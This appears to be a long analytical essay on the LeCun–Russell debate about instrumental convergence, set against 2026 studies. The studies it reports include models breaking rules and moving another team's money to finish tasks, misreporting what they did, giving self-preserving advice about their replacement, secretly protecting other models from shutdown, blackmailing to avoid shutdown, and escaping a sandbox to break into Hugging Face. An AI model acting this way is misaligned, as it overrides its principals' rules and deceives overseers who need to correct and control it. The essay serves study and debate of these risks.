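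The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of the 86, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Comparing the versions shows what made a difference:

- When the approved method was open, the models took the prohibited shortcut in 4 of 210 trials. When the researchers blocked that method, the number rose to 37.
- When the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the job, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower than when it was both permitted and useful.
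- Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. Adding existential stakes reduced the number of shortcuts by one in 210 trials.

This finding is the best evidence so far for the mechanism Russell described. The models responded to whether the shortcut would complete the task, whereas an agent merely acting out a story about a machine in danger should respond to dramatic wording. It also counts against LeCun's suggestion that instrumental goals have little influence on behaviour, at least for the Gemini models.

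It gives Russell less support on how often this happens. When an approved method was available, the models finished the job in 98.9 per cent of valid trials, nearly always by that method. Even when that method was blocked, they took the shortcut less than a fifth of the time. One model moved another team's money, but GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. An optimal policy for a score that counted only finished jobs would have moved the money.

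Simple corrections also helped, but they didn't eliminate the behaviour. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the approved method was blocked. Reminding them of the rules reduced this to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report that the job was stuck. LeCun's plan to correct bad behaviour also depends on people noticing it, and some of the models' final reports were wrong about what they had done. One described a transfer as approved when nobody had approved it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches don't prove deliberate deception.

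### Would a model recommend its own replacement?

A model can also resist by giving bad advice. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models about software upgrades in 1,000 invented scenarios. The new system always had a slightly better average score than the old one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once playing the old system and once playing the new one.

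The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one, but installing the new system when it plays the new one. Suppose the old system scores 80 and the new one 82. An unbiased model may decide that two points don't justify switching, but it should make the same decision in both roles.

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. The rate was 78 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4 and 61 per cent for GPT-5.2, but only 3.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The inconsistencies were most common when the new system was only marginally better. Models playing the old system invented costs of switching, then dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

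A model could score 100 per cent on this measure by arguing for whichever role it was given, without any drive to preserve itself. Migliarini and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. When playing the new system, models usually gave the same advice as they did as outsiders, but those with the highest rates often gave different advice when playing the old system, so most of the distortion came from the role that faced replacement. That still doesn't show whether a model was protecting anything or just playing its part well, and giving biased advice is very different from blocking an upgrade.

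One result does resemble instrumental reasoning. When the researchers described the new system as a retrained version of the old one, the rate fell by 9 percentage points in an ordinary Qwen model and by 17 in a version trained to reason at length. An agent that cares only about its task has little reason to object to a successor that will continue the task. Bostrom made this point when he wrote that a software agent need not care about any one copy of itself.

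A direct instruction to accept replacement lowered the ordinary Qwen model's rate from 77 to 32 per cent, and the reasoning version's from 33 to 3. The reasoning version's result supports LeCun's claim about easy fixes, but the ordinary model's counts against it. Migliarini and colleagues call the bias solvable, pointing to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a capable model with very little of it. But when they gave that model real test results, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, even weaker ones. It may have been deferring instead of judging well, and a model's advice on replacement isn't much use if it always recommends being replaced. The problem also doesn't simply shrink with each release. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20 per cent, and its successor's was three times as high.

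### Results that fit neither argument

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports an experiment with a result that neither man's argument would lead one to expect. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, such as assessing another model's work. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, and the instructions didn't stress the importance of any goal. All seven nevertheless acted to keep the other model running, and most hid what they were doing. In 99.7 per cent of one set of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with.

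Russell argued in 2019 that a machine would have a reason to protect itself when this helps with its task. Here, protecting another system meant doing the task badly. Loyalty learned from human writing, like the survival instinct Russell now talks about, would explain the behaviour better, as would an exaggerated idea of harm, which safety training might produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, said her team didn't know the cause.

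Gemini 3 Pro blocked its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1 per cent when it had none. Its task can't fully explain this difference.

Earlier experiments by Anthropic are just as hard to classify. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would blackmail people in fictional offices to avoid being shut down. Most still did so when they had no explicit goal and when the replacement had the same aims, according to a passage quoted under the DeepMind post. An agent that wanted to survive only to achieve its aims would have had little reason to resist a replacement that shared them. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' doubts about whether the situation was real.

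Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 that attributed most such behaviour to instructions stressing how important the goal was. Without that language, the risk of a model scheming to save itself dropped almost to nothing, and businesses rarely write such instructions. This supports LeCun's view that bad set-ups cause the problem, but Song's experiment suggests that removing the language isn't always enough.

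### Can training remove the problem?

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail. This is a good example of what LeCun argued in 2019, that people could correct bad behaviour after seeing it. But the article also describes four other kinds of misconduct in newer models. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures in simulated workplaces, so their results are weak evidence of how often such misconduct happens in real ones. The results do show that correcting the behaviour in one test leaves other kinds of misconduct to find.

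In October LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, as 박 reported. Dangerous actions are harder to train away than dangerous answers, because an agent may have a chance to act dangerously in a situation that nobody thought to include in its training.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests whether training a model to pursue an objective makes it more likely to resist, using 16 successive versions of OLMo-3 and 76 tasks.

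| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 of 76 (25%) |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 of 76 (38%) |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 35 of 76 (46%) |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 (12%) |

The last figure is the lowest, whereas it should be the highest if optimising an objective steadily strengthened instrumental goals. More than half of the earlier rise also happened before reinforcement learning began. This is evidence against the view that more training always means more resistance. It is weaker evidence against Russell's argument, because this training rewarded correct answers to questions in subjects such as maths and programming, where a model has little to gain from staying switched on. Training an agent to run a business for a year could have a different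 effect.

The peak is also uncertain, because the two AI models that judged the answers agreed on only 55 per cent of them at step 200, compared with 88 per cent at the end. The evidence for the fall below the starting point is stronger, though it comes from one small model family.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called it the first real case of AI escaping human control, though the immediate consequences were limited.

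Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took it as a warning not to make AI smarter. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted him alongside Zahra Timsah, who runs the AI governance company i-GENTIC AI. Timsah drew the more modest conclusion that AI needs its seat belts, air bags and brakes "before the car starts driving". LeCun had used the same comparison in 2019, when he asked who would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

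LeCun argued in October that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He told Forlini that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

OpenAI had asked the models to carry out advanced attacks as a test, but not to attack Hugging Face. According to Ortutay and colleagues, the models apparently chose that target themselves to get information they needed for the task. LeCun's description is therefore accurate only if "what they've been asked to do" means completing the task by any available method. Russell had been describing this problem for years, in which a machine does what people ask rather than what they want. The models pursued an instrumental goal that nobody had given them,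 though the goal was to gain resources, not to avoid shutdown.

LeCun's reading also conflicts with his confidence in 2019, since he now says that one of the world's leading AI companies used horribly designed sandboxes. If he is right about that, he was wrong to rely on developers being careful. Calling the incident "totally preventable" doesn't resolve this conflict, because an accident that people could have prevented, like most car crashes, is still an accident.

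His earlier claim was narrower, however, and covered only superintelligent machines with no safeguards at all. OpenAI's models were not superintelligent, and the company had tried to isolate them, though it had deliberately reduced their guardrails for the test. LeCun had also said that mistakes would happen and that people would correct them. The July attack fits that account as long as developers do correct them and the next failure is also small enough to learn from.

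Etzioni debated the incident with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in a video for the *New York Post*. Etzioni (2026) reported in *Etzioni on AI* on 11 October that they disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error.

It could be both. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger attacks a visitor, the keeper's mistake explains how the tiger got out, but not why it attacked. Similarly, better sandboxes would have prevented the July attack, but they are needed partly because of what the models did once they could get out.

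### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio has changed his views more than any other participant. In 2019 he agreed with LeCun that dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made him doubt this. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023 he began to speak of 5 to 20 years.

In March 2023 Bengio and Russell signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May both signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That month Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety first if he had realised how fast AI would move.

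He explained his reasoning in an essay, "How Rogue AIs May Arise". Brains are biological machines, so he saw no reason why people couldn't build an artificial one that learned equally well. It would have advantages that people lack. For example, thousands of copies could each learn something different and share it at once. If such a machine pursued goals that didn't properly include human well-being, it could do enormous harm, partly because self-preservation would be useful to it. He also feared that somebody would build a dangerous machine on purpose.

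He already worried about badly chosen objectives and greedy developers in 2019, so little of this would have been new to him then. He has mainly changed his estimate of how much time is left. His case is therefore most relevant to the dispute over whether it was too early to worry, and less relevant to whether a machine would resist being switched off.

LeCun saw the same progress and was not alarmed, largely because he considers language models a dead end. If a different technology is needed, ChatGPT's success is weak evidence that human-level AI is close. He and Russell could agree on the coffee argument and still disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

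Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with them, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He now gives an argument much like Russell's. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported him saying in September that AI may derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. Forlini describes LeCun as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned.

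LeCun told her that many people who work on AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. He also accused its followers in AI laboratories of paranoia. Whether or not he is right, this doesn't explain the views of Bengio or Hinton, who had little connection with the movement when they helped to create modern AI. People's motives also don't determine whether their arguments are sound.

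### The Munk Debate

At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark supported the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

Bengio and Tegmark only had to show that the risk was large enough to take seriously, while their opponents had to show that it was negligible or that people could be relied on to prevent it. LeCun argued again that engineers would build machines with safe objectives and improve them step by step, as they had with aircraft. Mitchell thought the disaster scenarios were too speculative and warned that they distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

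| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won with a gain of three percentage points, although nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The totals don't show how many people changed their minds, because the gain would be the same if three voters in every hundred moved to LeCun's side or if 13 did and ten moved the other way.

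The vote also can't show which argument persuaded anyone. Someone could have voted against the motion because she thought machines would never resist shutdown, or because she expected them to resist and fail.

### Should AI have goals?

By 2026 LeCun and Bengio disagreed about what kind of AI to build as well as about its dangers. LeCun plans to build machines with goals and guardrails, whereas Bengio thinks the most capable systems would be safer with no goals of their own.

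He and his co-authors proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in the February 2025 paper "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", and he founded LawZero that year to develop it. One part of Scientist AI produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to understand the world without trying to change it. For example, it should give the probability that a drug will work, but have no goal that depends on whether anyone takes the drug.

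It also keeps several theories in mind instead of settling on the likeliest. The probability of harm from an action is

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

where the sum covers all the theories under consideration. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old hospital records, and three theories might describe how the hospital uses them. On the likeliest theory, with a probability of 0.7, nobody needs the records and deleting them does no harm. On the next, with a probability of 0.2, there is a 1 per cent chance of harm. On the last, with a probability of 0.1, doctors still rely on the records and the chance is 50 per cent. The total is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.052, or about 5 per cent. If the hospital accepts no more than 1 per cent, Scientist AI should block the deletion. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would have allowed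 it.

Like Russell, Bengio is using uncertainty to make a machine cautious. Russell's machine acts for people while it learns what they want, whereas Bengio's only makes predictions. Bengio's machine has no preferences about what happens, so it lacks the coffee robot's reason to avoid being switched off.

Used in this way, Scientist AI is also a version of the guardian machine LeCun proposed in 2019. Unlike a guardian with a fixed goal, it would have no reason of its own to stay on. But Bengio's warning to LeCun about critics that make mistakes also applies to Bengio's design, because a capable agent may find the harmful plans that Scientist AI wrongly approves.

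LeCun could object that people want machines that do things. A company that needs trips booked and software written won't be satisfied with a list of probabilities, and somebody else will sell it an agent. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A person or a short program could ask Scientist AI which action is most likely to make a million dollars, take that action, and ask again. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor doesn't.

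Bengio's proposal doesn't require everyone to give up agents, since Scientist AI could check what the agents do. But people would have to use it that way, and the question he raised in 2019 about greedy developers is no easier to answer for this design.

The recent experiments raise a harder question for LeCun about whether guardrails can cover every harmful method. In *Instrumental Choices*, some models broke rules because this helped them finish a job. The machines he proposes would search for the best way to finish a job every time they acted, so they would rely even more on such guardrails. He expects engineers to build them successfully, but nobody has yet built a machine of this kind capable enough to test whether they can.

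### What Etzioni now accepts

In 2020 Etzioni wrote that people would have "ample time" to design off switches once the early warning signs of human-level AI, which he called canaries, began to appear. In October 2026 he called for more precautions right away. He and Tegmark agreed that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

Etzioni had already proposed rules for AI in the *New York Times* in 2017, so this doesn't show that he has changed his mind. He can support limits on what agents may access because he regards agents as unreliable tools, without accepting that they have dangerous aims of their own.

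Tegmark can support the same limits because he fears what the agents might do. An agent with no access to another company's computers can't break into them, whether the fault lies with the agent or the people who set it to work.

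## Who answered whose strongest arguments?

To engage with an argument, a person has to restate it in a form its author would accept and then reply to that version. If an engineer warns that a bridge may collapse under lorries, and the mayor replies that bicycles cross it every day, his reply is true but doesn't engage with her warning. He would engage with it by replying that lorries will never use the bridge, even if he turned out to be wrong.

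The table shows how eight arguments from 2016 and 2019 fared by this standard. "Partly answered" means the reply addressed only part of the argument or a weaker version of it. "Ignored" means only that nobody replied to the point in the published exchange. Someone who didn't reply may still have had a good answer.

| Argument at its strongest | Who made it | Best reply at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
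| A survey about dates can't show that experts see no danger | Dafoe and Russell | Etzioni repeated that he had offered data on risk | Ignored |
| Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to avoid shutdown | Olds and Russell | LeCun: the reason ends with the task, and designers can add safeguards | Answered, once Bengio asked |
| People can create an existential threat without designing one, as with climate change | Russell | None | Ignored |
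| Intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate | LeCun and Zador | Russell: a machine needs only a goal to be dangerous | Answered |
| Attacking people is risky, so it would rarely be the best plan | Zador | Russell: it is the best plan in the model as he defined it | Partly answered |
| People can change a machine's objective when it causes harm | LeCun | Russell: Facebook had to do this because it had chosen the wrong objective | Partly answered |
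| A specialised guardian machine would defeat a rogue one | LeCun | Bengio: machines that judge other machines make systematic mistakes | Partly answered |
| AI systems of 2019 did what they had learned, without regard to their objective | LeCun | None | Ignored |

Etzioni, LeCun and Russell each ignored one of these arguments. Russell also gave incomplete answers to several other arguments, but he faced more than anyone else and so had more chances to fall short.

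### Etzioni's silence about danger

Etzioni could easily have conceded the main criticism of his survey, because he had already accepted most of it. In October 2016, shortly before Dafoe and Russell's reply, he told *Scientific American* for its article *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that he had surveyed the fellows to get a time frame, and that it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom humanity over a thousand years or more. He therefore knew that his survey was about dates and that a distant date doesn't rule out danger. But when he listed his points of agreement with Dafoe and Russell in November, he left this point out.

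Etzioni also misdescribed his survey question in the interview. He said he had asked when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense, but the survey asked about superintelligence, a much higher level of ability. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2060 would have answered "more than 25 years", and anyone relying on the interview would wrongly think she expected no human-level AI before 2041.

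Dafoe and Russell did better by the same standard. They set out Etzioni's reasoning step by step, replied to it, and mentioned that even he had acknowledged the challenges AI could pose. But they also wrote that he "springs his trap", as if he had chosen his question to get distant dates. They gave no evidence of this, and he would hardly have accepted the description.

Etzioni could have made a better case for waiting. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on his 2020 article about warning signs, a reader pointed out that people would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before putting self-driving cars and AI doctors into everyday use. If so, some of the preparation would be a normal part of building useful products. The reader added that it is a separate question whether those solutions would work for much more capable machines.

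### LeCun and the shutdown argument

LeCun and Zador didn't mention instrumental convergence in their Scientific American article. LeCun already knew the argument from Russell's remarks in *Vanity Fair*, and Muehlhauser (2016) had put it to him in public even earlier, in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun had written on Facebook in early 2016 that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, and compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser answered that people worried about instrumental goals that happen to harm humanity, and that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent machines.

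Muehlhauser quoted an explanation by Russell that is more general than the coffee example. A system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. For example, if a program that plans a courier's day is scored only on parcels delivered, and each hour of rest means ten fewer parcels, it will set rest to zero without being told to.

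LeCun and Zador concluded that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental takeover, but they left out the main argument for taking that threat seriously. LeCun may never have seen Muehlhauser's post, and a short opinion piece about *The Terminator* can't cover every worry about AI, but this argument bears directly on their conclusion.

LeCun engaged with the argument in the thread after Bengio asked him to. He restated it as the claim that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, and so will develop self-preservation as a subgoal. This was a fair restatement, close to Russell's own wording, and LeCun gave five numbered replies to it. A few comments later, he represented Russell less fairly, describing him as arguing about "emotions of survival".

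Muehlhauser also left unanswered LeCun's 2016 proposal for a specialised AI that would destroy a malevolent one, because LeCun had labelled the post as not really serious. In 2019 LeCun made the same proposal seriously. In 2016, but not in the 2019 thread, he supported it by arguing that a rogue machine must use some of its resources to take over the world, while its opponent can use everything to stop it. If each has 100 computers and the takeover needs 60, the rogue has only 40 left to defend itself.

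This is a better argument than the claim that specialised machines always win, and nobody in the thread had the chance to answer it. One possible answer is that a rogue machine able to plan would first use all 100 computers against the guardian, then begin the takeover.

### Russell's joke about 2 + 2

Russell gave his poorest answer to Zador, who had objected that attacking people is risky. Russell joked about the calculation, when he could have accepted that the risk matters and pointed out that it weakens the robot's reason to attack without removing its reason to stay on.

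Zador didn't restate Russell's claim fairly either. Russell's model contained one person and one button, but Zador replied that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan. A robot could have good reason to disable its owner without having any reason to start a war with everyone else.

### The points nobody took up

In the archived thread, Russell made no reply to LeCun's best technical objection, that trained systems run without regard to their objective.

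Russell could have partly answered LeCun with one of his favourite examples, the social media feed. A feed that keeps learning from each click is still adjusting itself to raise its score while people use it, so LeCun's description wouldn't fit. Russell would still have had to admit that it fitted many other systems, such as a photo-labelling program that stops learning before anyone uses it.

LeCun never replied to Russell's example of climate change, but he seems to have moved away from his claim that existential threats have to be designed. In his last comment in the archive, he described the remaining disagreement as one about the risk of "inadvertently" producing dangerous systems, which suggests he accepted that such threats could arise by accident.

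In the same comment LeCun listed four things that he and Russell might agree on:

- People can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children.

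Russell didn't respond to the list in the archived thread, though he could have accepted much of it. The first item is one of his reasons for giving up fixed objectives. The last resembles his proposal in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) that safe machines should learn what people want from how people behave.

He would probably have objected to the third item as it stands, because people can correct bad effects after they emerge only if the effects can still be undone and the machine doesn't resist correction. Even so, the list was the best chance anyone offered to find out exactly where the two men disagreed. The archive ends with Bengio accepting the list's reasoning and returning to his worry about agents becoming too powerful.

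### Bengio's summary

About halfway through the exchange, Bengio made the only attempt to restate both positions, setting them out as a series of replies. LeCun and Zador think it would be stupid to give machines an instinct for dominance. Russell answers that imperfect value alignment and the subgoals a machine sets itself can create danger without such an instinct. LeCun and Zador say that people would be stupid not to program in laws to protect humans. Russell doubts that anyone can do this without leaving gaps that a powerful AI could exploit, as powerful companies exploit gaps in the law. LeCun and Zador also propose defensive robots, which Russell seems to think could make things worse.

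Bengio's account was clearly better than what the others had written about each other. He kept Russell's argument separate from any talk of emotions and credited LeCun with proposing safeguards. He concluded that the disagreement "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". He thought it was reasonable to expect that people would manage this in future, but not certain, and he suspected that Russell was less willing than the others to accept the remaining risk.

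He also left out several important points, including LeCun's proposal to update objectives, Zador's warning that people would retaliate, and Russell's call to change the way people build AI. LeCun relied on his proposal more heavily as the thread went on. He also treated LeCun and Zador as a pair and so attributed armed robots to both, although only Zador had talked about weapons.

LeCun corrected two points, saying that laws have long set objectives for companies and governments and that his guardians would be like police, not soldiers.

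Zador wrote that he agreed with much of the summary, including that value alignment is important and unsolved. This was the biggest concession in the thread, because he and LeCun hadn't mentioned the problem in their article. He compared AI with earlier technologies that had unexpected effects. People used to recite the whole *Odyssey*, he said, but books weakened their memories, and better food production contributed to an epidemic of obesity. He still called killer robots a distraction, but allowed that they might serve as a metaphor for the frightening things a powerful new technology could do.

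Russell neither accepted nor corrected the summary in the archive. This is unfortunate because Bengio had to guess Russell's view of defensive robots from a joke about the NRA.

### What readers thought of the thread

When the thread appeared, Alex Turner was working on some of the first theorems about power-seeking, which he later proved. He wrote a critical review of the thread about a year and a half after it appeared. He thought the participants had never stated the question they should have been debating. That question was how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it, given an environment and people's beliefs about the agent's possible objectives. He found the debate very confused without that question. He doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind, and he wouldn't have used the thread to introduce a newcomer to the subject.

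A shared question would have helped Russell and Zador, who were arguing about models with different costs. But Turner's question wouldn't have settled everything, because philosophers still dispute what his theorems imply about real machines. Some of the disagreement was about people, such as whether companies would be careless enough to leave out safeguards, and no theorem about optimal policies can answer that.

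Turner did credit LeCun and Zador with one good question: why would an objective that people choose have to reward seeking power? A commenter on his review also strengthened LeCun's remark about orangutans, stating the point better than anyone on Russell's side of the thread had. Some fairly intelligent animals seek power and others don't, the commenter argued, so agents that don't seek power are possible. Since engineers will be trying to build that kind, the commenter asked why anyone should expect them to end up with the power-seeking kind.

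Other readers valued the thread as a record of experts' views. One commenter on *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* found it useful for understanding experts who aren't worried. As this reader understood them, they expect alignment to be easy and control measures to cover any gaps. Another thought the discussion didn't stand well on its own but could help people wanting to know what leaders in the field believed.

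One reader traced the disagreement to how the two men work. LeCun likes to build things, fix problems as they appear and explain the results later, while Russell wants a theory first. If that is right, each was recommending the method he already trusted in research as the way to make AI safe. LeCun's record in deep learning is good evidence that tinkering produces capable systems, but weaker evidence that it will make them safe.

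### Did the format and the insults matter?

The reader who praised Bengio's moderating also thought that Russell's early "zingers" could easily have derailed the discussion. LeCun also used harsh language, talking about "moronic objectives" and unbelievable stupidity, but he was describing imaginary engineers, while Russell was mocking a real colleague.

The earlier insults affected what people wrote. LeCun spent part of his first reply on Russell's remarks in *Vanity Fair*. But the accusation that he didn't understand the argument gave him a reason to show that he did, which led to his best restatement of it.

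Facebook's format explains only part of the confusion. It wasn't always clear there who was answering whom, and nobody was obliged to answer. But in 2016 a magazine gave Etzioni space to respond, and he still didn't address the main criticism. Bengio also commented on Facebook, where LeCun gave his fullest answer in reply to Bengio's polite question and Zador made his concession in response to Bengio's summary.

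### Russell's chapter on the sceptics

Russell had much more room in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. He had finished it before the thread began, so it wasn't a reply to what LeCun and Zador wrote there. In Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", he sorts the objections into denials that there is a problem, reasons for not working on it, and instant solutions. He adapted the chapter for an engineering magazine that month, under the title *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

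Russell began with the worst objections, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and that nobody worries about proving horses safe although they are stronger than people. He attributed these to well-known AI researchers but chose not to name them, which spared them embarrassment but prevents readers from checking whether they would accept his wording.

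Russell treated named opponents more carefully, though he did not always answer their strongest arguments. He answered Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by imagining that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He wrote that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. He thought AI was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

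These are good replies to the short version of Ng's remark. Ng had also said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. The asteroid analogy doesn't address this, because people would know what they had to deflect. Russell answers that part in the rest of his book, where he sets out a research programme.

Russell's reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks partly succeeds. Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell called the opposite "inevitable", but then said the machine may well be aware of the problems and simply not count them as problems. He therefore agrees with Brooks about understanding, but his point is that understanding isn't enough unless the machine also cares.

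Russell then used the objection to improve his own argument, which is more than the standard requires. He suggested that people find such a machine stupid because they care about what others want and know that they don't fully know what that is. He proposed building both traits into machines.

Russell quoted LeCun's view that AIs will have no self-preservation instincts unless people build them in. He answered in print that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway", as subgoals of whatever objective people give it. The reasoning is the same as in the coffee example, but here he called subgoals "emotions", whereas in the thread he insisted that his argument had nothing to do with emotions. This inconsistency partly excuses LeCun for confusing the two.

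In his next chapter, Russell came closer to answering LeCun's plan for updating objectives, though he didn't mention LeCun. He wrote that the best strategy for a machine with the wrong objective might include deceiving people into thinking the objective was reasonable, to gain enough time to achieve it. This is a much better reply than his point about Facebook, because it explains why people might not notice that anything needed correcting.

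Chapter 6 also covers off switches, sealed computers, teams of people and machines, and brain implants. It doesn't cover guardian machines, even though both LeCun and Etzioni had proposed them in 2016. In his Scientific American interview, Etzioni described a modest version, in which one program might check that a bank's loan software complied with the law and didn't use postcodes as a substitute for race.

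Russell was open to sealing a machine off. He described a system that could only answer questions and had no direct access to the outside world. He warned that it might try to break out to get more computing power, but thought some of these problems might have solutions. At a 2018 workshop, he and others discussed what they would do if they knew superintelligent AI would arrive within ten years. He said he would persuade the developers to build such a question-answering system first and hold off on machines that act for themselves.

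Russell claimed that he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would present a serious risk. Few of his critics needed to object to that view. His challenge was easy to win because it left out the point LeCun disputed. LeCun agreed that a badly designed machine could be dangerous, but denied that competent people would build one and then fail to correct it.

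In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander enjoyed the bluntness, calling the chapter a highlight and describing Russell as declaring other top AI scientists "super wrong". Alexander was a friendly reader, and Russell had quoted him with approval in the same chapter. Alexander had joked that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on preliminary aspects of the problem and both think nobody should panic, differing only in which point they stress.

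LeCun's side of the 2019 exchange is a short article and a string of comments, so it is hard to compare with a book. He has since explained at length how he would build machines that people can control. That is a serious answer to Russell, but it offers a rival design and doesn't address Russell's arguments one by one.

Much of Russell's chapter doesn't apply to LeCun. Russell spent several pages on people who call superhuman AI impossible or meaningless, but LeCun said in his 2026 conversation with Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. The passages most relevant to LeCun's position are the few lines about built-in drives and the warning that a machine might hide a bad objective from the people trying to correct it.
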